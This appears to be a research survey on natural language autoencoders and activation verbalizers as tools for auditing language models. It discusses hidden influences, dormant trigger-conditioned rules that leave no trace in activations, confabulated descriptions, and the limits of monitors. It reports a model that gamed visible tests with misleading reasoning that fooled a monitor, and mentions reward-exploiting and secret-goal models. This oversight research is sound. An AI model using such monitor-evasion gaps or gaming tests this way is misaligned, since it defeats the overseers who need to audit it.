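Bazzani and Mossing asked the narrower question of whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. The model answered each final question five times with the hint, a black square, next to a wrong option and five times without it. The researchers kept the questions on which at least four of the five answers agreed. This left 438 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 438 of matched difficulty in which it had not. The judge read a description of the activation at the last square, along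 with 48 other descriptions, each labeled with the correct verdict.

Training beyond the first 100 iterations did not raise the scores, and neither did a better design. Bazzani and Mossing therefore suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* suggests that a model's activations contain some of the information missing from their descriptions. Sood gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model survey questions with and without pressure toward one answer, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier using the words in the descriptions recovered the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but it reached only about 0.58 to 0.60 when predicting whether the pressure had changed that answer. A linear probe on the same activations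 predicted this better. On one set of questions, it scored 0.77 using a single dimension, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions.

Sood also tested whether an NLA's training would reward a verbalizer for reporting the influence. It would not, because adding a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had influenced the model helped the reconstructor no more than adding the opposite sentence. Šekrst and Geld point out a parallel with chain of thought, which is judged by whether the answer is right. A model can reach the right answer, and a verbalizer can enable an accurate reconstruction, without giving the real reasons for the model's behaviour.

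The probe's success may be compatible with Bazzani and Mossing's view. A model unsure of its answer is presumably easier to sway, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting uncertainty. Bazzani and Mossing matched their cases for difficulty, which would make uncertainty much less useful as a clue. On this reading, the activation shows that the model was easy to sway, but contains much less information about whether it would have answered differently without the pressure.

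Interventions can locate an influence that a model leaves out of its responses. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models moral dilemmas with a suggestion that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. They then kept each response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for every next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. By editing activations, they traced much of the influence to the question itself and to filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, which an overseer choosing tokens to describe would probably skip.

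Their results also give a reason to doubt reconstruction as a training goal. They trained a small network to edit the model's activations as if the suggestion had been added or removed. Training it to match the activations recovered 20.4% of the change in DeepSeek's output probabilities, while training it to match the probabilities recovered 47.8%. For the other model, Gemma-4-E4B, matching the activations moved the probabilities further from the target. An NLA's reward also depends on matching activations, so a good reconstruction may omit the part of an activation that changes behavior.

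### Rules that exist only in the weights

In all of these tests, the influence was already in the prompt. A dormant rule is harder to find because its condition hasn't arisen. In a simplified network, a single unit in an MLP could implement such a rule by adding this update to the activation *h*:

*m* = *v* · max(0, *w*·*h* − *b*)

The vector *w* detects the trigger, *b* is a threshold, and *v* sets off the unusual behavior. As long as *w*·*h* stays below *b*, the update is exactly zero, and the model has the same activations as one without the rule. Let *Y* be whether the rule exists, *H* the activations, and *Z* the description made from them. Then *I*(*Y*;*H*) = 0, and by the data processing inequality *I*(*Y*;*Z*) = 0. No description made from those activations alone can reveal the rule, however good the verbalizer is. The rule exists only in the weights *w*, *b* and *v*.

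However, an NLA's verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model, so it may inherit the rule in its own weights. It could then produce text about the rule even when the activation contains no trace of it. That text might help an auditor, but it would not describe the model's current state.

A model may also have learned facts about its own rule, and a conversation on the subject can bring those facts into its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this with the reward-exploiting Haiku 3.5. Descriptions of its activations mentioned reward-model bias even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" But Haiku 3.5's training had included many documents about its biases. A model that learned a rule only from examples might not have learned any facts about that rule.

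If an overseer can't detect a conditional behaviour without its trigger, the audit has to include the trigger. When a trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that an audit of 1,000 ordinary conversations won't include it. Describing the model's internal states at every token in those conversations would not improve the odds.

### Describing the difference between two models

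Real training rarely adds a rule as cleanly as the formula suggests. It changes many weights slightly, and some of the effect spreads to unrelated inputs. An overseer who has the model from before the training can look for this by running both versions on the same text *x* and subtracting:

Δ(*x*) = *h*(*x*; fine-tuned) − *h*(*x*; original)

The subtraction removes the topic, the grammar and everything else the two versions share. Even a shift as small as the one from the rare flag, which was 1% of the activation's squared length, would then be the whole difference, so the description would have nothing else to cover.

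Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with the released NLAs for four open models. They first checked that a verbalizer trained on whole activations can describe the result of arithmetic on them. For word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman". When the activations were taken at each word's own token, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the missing word (here, "queen").

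They then compared the secret-word models with their originals, using prompts unrelated to the game. For most of the models, the secret word appeared in descriptions of the differences, usually at tokens before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. An overseer could therefore find the word without choosing the right question or letting the model write anything. The descriptions need a comparison group, though, because "book" appeared for nearly every model, whatever its secret word.

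The method did less well with broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. An AI agent tried to infer the training from each tool's output, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with an existing method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the two versions of each model scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with the genre and format of a text and mention its subject only in passing, which misled the agent.

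Further training may help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer for naming the answers to analogies and the secret words of six models. It then also mentioned the secrets of new models in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The overseer also needs a verbalizer that works on both versions. The released verbalizers mostly still worked after light fine-tuning, as Torrielli and colleagues had also found when they used them unchanged on secret-word models. But the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer was unusable on a version of that model that had been heavily trained further on code. Turning a base model into a commercial assistant can take at least as much training, so an overseer might have to compare a series of closely spaced checkpoints.

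The secret-word results probably overstate how readable a dormant rule would be. The game seems to be active in the trained model all the time, so the word is readable before the user has said anything. Even so, prompts that asked for the secret produced shifts roughly three to five times as large as neutral prompts did, measured by squared distance. A rule with a narrow trigger could produce a far smaller shift on neutral prompts, and the rule in the formula would produce none.

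The NLA rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so it can describe a very small difference that is mostly noise as fluently as a large one. An overseer should measure the size of the difference before reading the description, and should not take a small difference on ordinary prompts as evidence that the training added no rule.

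## False claims in descriptions that reconstruct well

A verbalizer can write fluently about noise, and it also makes false claims about ordinary activations. Researchers call a claim a confabulation if it sounds plausible but is untrue of the text or state it describes. Unlike an omission, which leaves the overseer uninformed, a confabulation can lead auditors to look for a goal the model never had, or to accept an innocent explanation that hides a real one. Training on reconstruction offers limited protection, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a description that contains many false claims.

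### How often claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong about passages resembling pretraining text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims each description made about its passage, sorted them by specificity, and checked them against the passage. The passages supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities such as named people, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. These figures are rough because Haiku made some mistakes as a judge.

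Most of the false claims were close to what the text actually contained. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. Someone who had only the description would have no reason to doubt it.

Repetition helps to separate true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at the last 10 tokens of each passage and found that true claims in the final description recurred in more of the earlier ones than false claims did. If a true claim were twice as likely to recur as a false one, seeing a claim recur would double the odds that it is true. The probability would rise from 28% to 44% for a claim about an entity, and from 64% to 78% for a claim about a theme. Repetition is weaker than independent evidence, though, because neighboring activations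 share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so an error in one description may well recur in the next.

The researchers also used the reconstructor to check claims, by deleting one at a time from a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results for single passages were noisy, so an overseer can't use this test to decide whether to believe a particular claim. Removing errors can also hurt reconstruction. When a model rewrote the descriptions to be coherent, which included removing claims that contradicted each other, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell substantially. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, but the pair was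 evidently helping the reconstructor.

### Why training keeps false claims

The best possible reconstructor turns a description *z* into the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer would write it:

*Ĥ*(*z*) = E[*H* | *Z* = *z*]

This average depends on when the verbalizer uses a phrase, not on whether the phrase is true. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for activations about cats. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap, and the pair would reconstruct the activations exactly as well as a pair that used the words correctly. The warm start discourages such wholesale swaps in real NLAs, but the loss does not.

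Training can even reward guesses that are usually wrong. Suppose the correct name of a university contributes a component of length 1 to the activation, and every other name would contribute a component at right angles to it. If the description gives no name, the squared error from this component is 1. Now suppose the verbalizer guesses a name, which is right with probability *p*, and the reconstructor adds that name's component at strength *c*. The expected error is

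*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)(1 + *c*²) = 1 − 2*pc* + *c*²

The error is lowest when *c* = *p*, where it equals 1 − *p*². If the guess is right 28% of the time, as the claims about entities were, the error falls from 1 to 0.92. The verbalizer therefore gets a higher reward by guessing than by leaving the name out, even though the guess is wrong 72% of the time. Guessing increases the reward further when the wrong name is related to the right one, as with Berkeley and Cornell, because the two components then overlap. This overlap would also explain why related false claims improved the reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

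More training does not necessarily make descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected it might, because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

### An NLA that starts from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how far an NLA can depart from the truth, in an experiment that Denamganaï discusses. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the text Claude wrote for the warm start. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one and false statements related to each passage for the other. A judge model then rated how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

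| Warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning barely improved the NLA that started from falsehoods, and it made the ordinary one much less accurate. Denamganaï points out that the work doesn't address whether the judge's ratings are valid. Errors by the judge could change the percentages but are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

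Reinforcement learning did remove a different kind of bad text. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, imitating the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but stopped completely within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

These results are compatible because the sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation. It therefore carried no information about the activation, and it took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. A false statement about a passage, however, changes with the passage. If the verbalizer tends to write one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court rulings, the falsehood can help the reconstructor distinguish the two kinds of text. Claude also usually quoted the last words of a passage correctly, even when instructed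 to write only falsehoods. The most recent words account for much of an activation's variance, so a description can be wrong about nearly everything else and still reconstruct well.

The Carthage result is somewhat reassuring for an overseer. If Claude's summaries gave every description the same irrelevant slant, training would probably remove it. But if the summaries interpreted every sign of hesitation in a text as an attempt to deceive, training might well preserve that mistake, because it would vary with the activation and help to identify it.

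### One false claim among many true ones

These experiments involve descriptions with many errors, but an overseer may need to know whether one particular claim is true. In Denamganaï's test of this, true accounts beat accounts of other activations every time but beat versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near the end of real users' conversations. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true account and had a language model change one claim in it, leaving at least 96% of the tokens as they were. The reconstructor then turned each version *c* into a vector, and the version whose vector pointed more nearly in the direction of the real activation *h* won:

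score(*c*) = cos(AR(*c*), *h*)

The 95% confidence interval for the 60.2% runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing more claims didn't clearly raise the true account's win rate, which was between 56% and 64% with one, two or four false claims.

One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival version differed only in saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". These are different areas of law, and a user who acted on advice about the wrong one could get into trouble. But the two words appear in similar texts, so the reconstructor produces similar vectors from the two descriptions.

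The geometry explains why the false claim costs so little. The 1.6 degrees by which a one-token change moves the reconstructed vector are almost at right angles to its existing error of 22 degrees, so the movement takes it hardly any farther from the target. For an exact right angle, the new error θ would satisfy

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives θ ≈ 22.06°. Denamganaï measured the same increase, an average of 0.06 degrees for a version with one false claim. Substituting a description of another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. An overseer who ranked accounts by how well they reconstruct would therefore often prefer a false account in the verbalizer's own words to a true one in different words.

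The reconstructor may still respond to truth as well as wording, but the evidence is weak. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the original won only 48% to 51% of the time. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than these swaps. They were somewhat easier, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Unfamiliar wording is another possible explanation for the poor result, but an unlikely one. The verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed their own way of using words, so that an outside model's changes made the reconstruction less accurate. To check this, Denamganaï had the outside model reword descriptions from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstructed vector by only 2.1% of the distance to a different conversation's vector, while shuffling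 the original words moved it by 15.2%. The reconstructor therefore depends more on word order than on exact word choice, and the false versions kept the original order and nearly all the original words. However, about 5% of the rewordings moved the vector by more than a quarter of the distance, and nothing in the text indicated which ones would.

The experiment covers one NLA for one small model, and every false claim was about something a reader could check in the conversation. The reconstructor might do better or worse with claims about what a model intends. The experiment also assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is doubtful because verbalizers for small models are often wrong. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would have pushed the result toward 50%. The reconstructed vectors may also contain more information about truth than their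 distance from the activation shows. On an easier test with altered wording, a classifier trained to use the reconstructor's output picked out the original description 90% of the time, compared with 53% using distance alone. Nobody has tried this classifier on the versions with false claims.

### Text that comes from elsewhere

Even a true claim can mislead an overseer if it comes from the prompt or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. One type gives the target model a country's name and asks the verbalizer for that country's currency. Li and colleagues compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA reader with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text but no activations. The table shows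 average accuracy over six types of question.

| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text alone on average, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target model's thinking. To test whether a verbalizer could be answering from a recovered prompt, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations. They then gave Llama the recovered text and the question, and it did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most types of question. The activations evidently contain enough of the prompt for a verbalizer to reconstruct it and answer from its own general knowledge.

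Three versions of PersonaQA, a test about invented people, were used to separate the target model's knowledge from the reader model's. In the first, people's attributes fit the stereotypes their names suggest. In the second, the attributes were shuffled, and in the third, the names, countries and foods were all made up. The target model learned the facts, and the reader had to name them from its internal states. The LatentQA reader named the person's country correctly 72% of the time in the stereotyped version, 3% in the shuffled version and 0% in the made-up one. An untrained Llama model that saw only the text got 36% of the countries right in the stereotyped version by guessing from the names.

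When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the reader's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. An overseer would have mistaken the reader's own associations for the target's. Li and colleagues then taught the made-up facts to the reader and not to the target. The target's activations couldn't contain those facts, but the LatentQA reader still gave the made-up favorite food 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the reader had learned which foods were possible, but a reader that relied only on the activations would have had no basis for any of them.

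These readers and their target models were small. The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on much more data did name some shuffled attributes, so verbalizers can extract some facts that they could not get from the text or their own knowledge. But in an ordinary audit it is still hard to tell where a claim came from, because the verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target and shares most of its knowledge.

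The released NLAs for open models also seem to get much of their text from the prompt. According to Denamganaï, Anurin (2026) found that they act largely as summarizers. Giving descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor reduced reconstruction quality only as much as undoing 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The second model's reconstructor should have gained little from the descriptions if they were mostly about the first model's peculiar inner workings. Some transfer would occur even with a perfect verbalizer, because different models presumably represent similar things when they read the same text. But Anurin also found that the descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations from the prompt, and attributed much of their success to ordinary summaries of it. This makes Denamganaï's perfect score on distinguishing activations less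 impressive, since a summary of a conversation is enough to tell it from other conversations.

An activation oracle can also draw its text from the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. For example, asking whether the assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern suggests an explanation, while asking why it gave that answer does not. In one case involving a request to bypass electronic locks, an oracle explained the behavior with an invented theory about memorable brand names. The researchers found the oracles' inventions harder to recognize than an NLA's. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

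### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction would not solve the problem. They divide a description into an identifying part, which picks out an activation, and a characterizing part, which gives its role in the model. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words to find the right vector. Replacing the explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only insofar as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. A good score is therefore evidence that the description picks out the right activation, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is true.

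An intervention can test the explanation directly. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier study in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, the substitution would have made no difference. Reconstruction can't provide this kind of evidence. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and a reconstructor might turn both into nearly the same vector, but only the first description indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

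Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" does not answer this objection, because the evidence about what the state does came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the deletion test covered only claims about the input text. The test therefore does not show whether a true claim about the model's reasoning helps reconstruction more than a false one.

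A verbalizer's explanations have been compared to those people gave in a 2005 psychology experiment. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and on some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but an overseer who reads that a model is hiding a goal has no such record to check the description against.

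Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a sample of characterizing claims by intervention, and reporting these claims separately from the identifying ones. They would also report how often a verbalizer's checkable claims are false, and treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims nobody can check. This last proposal may be too strict, because a claim about a model's reasoning is harder to verify than a quotation but not necessarily more likely to be wrong. A verbalizer might detect a model's strong suspicion of being tested more reliably than it detects someone's name. The error rate for checkable claims is a good reason for caution, but the rate for other claims could be higher or lower.

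Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat recurring themes in descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. A description that only identifies a concept can be enough to suggest such a hypothesis. In the language-switching case, they found the faulty training data by following up recurring references to Russian, even though the descriptions did not establish what the model was doing with that concept.

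Šekrst and Geld accept that outside checks work for ordinary behavior but object that such checks are missing for hidden goals, strategic deception and awareness of being tested, which are the main reasons for wanting the tool. The objection is strong for claims about what a model privately believes, but a hidden goal should have effects that an auditor can test. If a description suggests that a model favors chocolate because it thinks reward models do, the auditor can test whether the model also follows other supposed biases of reward models. A goal or suspicion that didn't change behavior in any testable way would be much harder to confirm, though it might also matter less.

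### Rewarding true claims

Since reconstruction doesn't reliably reward truth, Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding it separately. They took three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished their usual 500 iterations of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more. Claude Opus 4.8 received the text before the reading point, four possible continuations of it, and the descriptions of the activation. It gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy, which the researchers added to the usual reward:

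*r* = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² + β(*s* − 5)/4

They set β to 0.0213, so the judge's score could raise or lower the reward by at most 0.0213. This was enough to account for about half of the variation in reward. The share of true claims about the text rose substantially. Scores on the other tests didn't clearly fall, except that the NLAs became less likely to report a concept that researchers had injected into the activations.

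That exception may be a side effect of using the text as the standard of truth. An injected concept is present in the activation but not in the text, so mentioning it looks like a mistake to anyone who has only the text. The same would be true of a suspicion the model had never expressed. The judge's instructions neither credited nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, so the training did nothing directly to make those claims more accurate. Denamganaï proposes a different addition to the training, a reward for descriptions that help a reader choose the true account over a similar false one, but someone would still have to know which account was true.

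Bazzani and Mossing used only 50 iterations because an earlier attempt to penalize false claims throughout training had made the descriptions vague. For the Korean language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout avoided both errors by describing a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". For a list of music genres, the ordinary NLA described an independent music blog in Washington, DC, while the NLA trained for accuracy described a "music listing involving release or artist context". The researchers concluded that false claims had become rarer because the text was vaguer and more hedged, not because it was more informative.

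The judge's instructions were meant to discourage vagueness by giving vague statements almost no points. But errors lost points, so a vague statement was still safer than a guess. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A verbalizer that is right 28% of the time loses an average of 0.44 points by naming someone and nothing by staying vague. Because reconstruction rewards the guess while the judge penalizes it, the balance between the two rewards determines how specific the descriptions are.

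Some vagueness is an improvement, because "an American university" is more useful to an overseer than the name of the wrong university. But a verbalizer can also avoid false claims by leaving out nearly everything of interest. Even the short version of the training raised the descriptions' average vagueness, as rated by Opus 4.8, from 3.2 to 3.6. A lower rate of false claims is therefore an improvement only if the descriptions still convey as much about the activation as before.

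## How to measure what a description leaves out

A description's fraction of variance explained (FVE) covers the whole activation, but an overseer usually needs to know about one fact. Leaving out a rare suspicion might lower FVE by only 0.0001. Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares vectors, not claims. It also doesn't measure how strongly the model's later layers respond to what the description leaves out.

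Three other measurements come closer to what the overseer needs. The overseer can put the rebuilt activation back into the model and check the model's predictions. The overseer can also use probes to look for a known fact in the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, or test how much better a reader does with the activation than with the text alone.

### Putting the rebuilt activation back

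The overseer first runs the target model on a set of texts and records its next-token probabilities. The verbalizer then describes an activation from each text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description. The overseer scales the rebuilt activation to the original's length, puts it in the original's place and runs the remaining layers. If the predictions stay the same, the rebuilt activation has probably kept the information they depended on.

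*SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, scores the same kind of substitution in two ways. The first is the share of cross-entropy recovered:

recovered = [CE(average) − CE(rebuilt)] / [CE(average) − CE(original)]

Cross-entropy (CE) loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. The first score compares this loss when the model runs on the original activation, on the activation rebuilt from the description, and on the average activation over the dataset. If the loss is 6.0 with the average activation, 2.4 with the rebuilt one and 2.0 with the original, the rebuilt activation recovers 3.6 of the 4.0 difference, or 90%. The second score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original activation and with the rebuilt one, which also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next.

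Distance and KL divergence often rise together. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) rebuilds activations from small images instead of text, and its training pushes some images toward a target picture. At positions without this push, the reconstruction error averaged 0.214 and the KL divergence 0.242. At positions with a fairly strong push, they averaged 0.352 and 0.452. But one can also rise without the other. When Im and colleagues trained a network to match Gemma-4-E4B's activations, its output probabilities moved further from their target.

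The KL divergence can be small even when the change matters. Suppose the original activation gives a 2% chance that an agent's next command deletes a log, and the rebuilt one gives 0.1%. If the other probabilities keep their proportions, the divergence is only 0.06 bits, but the chance of deletion has fallen by 95%. The overseer should also compare longer continuations, because a suspicion that affects behavior a thousand tokens later may not change the next token.

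The model can also get the missing content elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to replace its planned rhyme. So if predictions don't change after a single replacement, the description may still be incomplete. Replacing the activations at every position in the layer prevents this, because everything that reaches later layers passes through that layer, but it requires a description for each token.

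Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a human reader would understand the description correctly. A verbalizer that consistently swapped "cat" and "dog" could pass this test, because the reconstructor can learn the swap, and still mislead a person.

### Probing what the reconstruction missed

When the overseer has labels for a fact, probes can help show where information about it is lost. Let *h* be the original activation, *ĥ* the activation rebuilt from the description, and *r* = *h* − *ĥ* the difference. The overseer trains a separate probe on each and tests the probes on new conversations.

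| Original | Rebuilt | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The fact survived |
| High | Low | High | The fact was lost |
| High | High | High | The fact survived, at least in part |
| Low | Low | Low | The activation lacks the fact, or the probe can't read it |

The third pattern is easy to misread as an omission. Suppose a fact adds 1 unit to the activation in some direction. A reconstructor that makes conservative estimates might restore only 0.7 units, even when the description states the fact. The other 0.3 units remain in the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, where a probe may detect them.

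Applying one probe to all three vectors gives a clearer picture. If *w* is the direction of a probe trained on the originals, then

*w*·*h* = *w*·*ĥ* + *w*·*r*

If the fact raises the score by an average of 2.0 on the original activations and 0.5 on the rebuilt ones, the reconstruction has lost three-quarters of the signal in that direction.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A probe may likewise find a fact in the difference that doesn't influence the model's behavior. To check, the overseer can remove the probe's direction from the original activation and see whether the behavior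 changes.

### Readers with and without the activation

To measure what a reader gets from the words, which neither earlier test does, the overseer can train one reader on the descriptions alone and another on the descriptions plus the activations, then compare how well they predict the fact. The readers are usually models, and the standard measure is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a reader assigned to the right answer, averaged over cases.

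The theory behind this comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who introduced usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent without the key can't use any of it. They therefore define information relative to a class of readers:

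usable(*X*→*Y*) = loss(*Y*) − loss(*Y*|*X*)

Here loss(*Y*) is the lowest log loss that any reader in the class can achieve without seeing *X*, and loss(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest with *X*. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. With a limited class, usable information also depends on how *X* encodes the information. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that a reversible scrambling of *X* leaves its mutual information with *Y* unchanged but destroys the usable information.

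Computation can also make information easier to use. As *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out, usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. A description can therefore be more useful than the activation it came from, so comparing a reader of one with a reader of the other could hide an omission. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving both readers the same baseline, which here is the description *Z*:

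usable(*H*→*Y*|*Z*) = loss(*Y*|*Z*) − loss(*Y*|*Z*,*H*)

Both readers get the description. The first also gets a vector of zeros in place of the activation *H*, while the second gets the real activation. Comparing them therefore doesn't count information in the activation that is already in the description.

Suppose a yes-or-no fact is true half the time, so guessing gives a log loss of 1 bit. If the loss falls to 0.60 bits with the text alone and 0.25 bits with both the text and the activation, the text provides 0.40 usable bits and the activation adds another 0.35. This additional amount is the usable residual information, a practical counterpart to the residual information *I*(*Y*;*H*|*Z*).

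The true residual information could be smaller or larger than 0.35 bits, because this figure is the difference between two losses and a better reader could lower either one. The figure is therefore not a minimum, even though a single reader's performance does give a minimum for the information in what it reads. The table shows how each case could happen.

| Case | Loss with text | Loss with text and activation | Residual |
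|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Text reader overlooked clues | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Activation reader overlooked clues | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The result depends on how capable the readers are. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a trained large language model is not guaranteed to be the best reader in its class. The overseer should give both readers the same base model and the same amount of training, then repeat the comparison with stronger readers. If the gap closes as the text reader improves, the description contained the fact in a form that the weaker reader couldn't use.

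### Two sources of error in a reader

Work on monitoring chains of thought helps explain why a reader fails. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare a practical monitor with an ideal one. The monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning and has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. They show that its error, measured as KL divergence from the ideal monitor's predictions, is at most the sum of two terms:

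error ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges the output once it has it. If the two sum to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for code that passed two visible tests and for reasoning that a monitor approved of. In one case, the model wrote that it would go through a list of items and skip the nested ones. Its code just returned the expected answer for each of the two tests, and the monitor found nothing wrong. By the definitions above, this looks like an information gap, because the reasoning misled the monitor about the code that would follow. Anwar and colleagues still expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which have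 little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. They cite cases where misleading rationalizations distracted monitors.

Readers of descriptions can make both errors. A reader who takes "plans to report the failure" as a near certainty, when the agent reports it only 55% of the time, has an information gap and needs examples of descriptions paired with what the model went on to do. A reader who correctly predicts that the agent will edit a test, but mistakes the edit for routine maintenance, makes an elicitation error. This reader needs a clearer definition of the problem or more ability to judge it.

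One of their remedies, using the monitored model as its own monitor, does not carry over to a verbalizer's descriptions. It removes the information gap for a chain of thought because the model's output probabilities already depend on that text. They don't depend on the verbalizer's descriptions, so the model could misread them as badly as any other reader.

Neither error accounts for information missing from the text. Anwar and colleagues calculate how much information about a balanced yes-or-no fact a text must contain for a reader to reach a given accuracy. The minimum is 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. If a description carried only 0.40 bits, even an ideal reader would be right at most about 85% of the time, and the overseer would need a more informative description to do better.

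### Where access to activations can help

An overseer normally has the transcript as well as the description, so the activation is worth reading only if it adds information that neither contains. To find out when it can, Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the input, the hidden state and the whole process by what is needed to settle them. The transcript alone settles claims about the input. The activation settles a claim about the hidden state, because every computation that could have produced that activation would make the claim true. An example might be a claim about which secret word the model has learned but not mentioned. Claims about the whole process depend on the entire computation, including the weights and the other activations. An example could be the claim that a number in the answer came from an earlier token and not from a tool's output.

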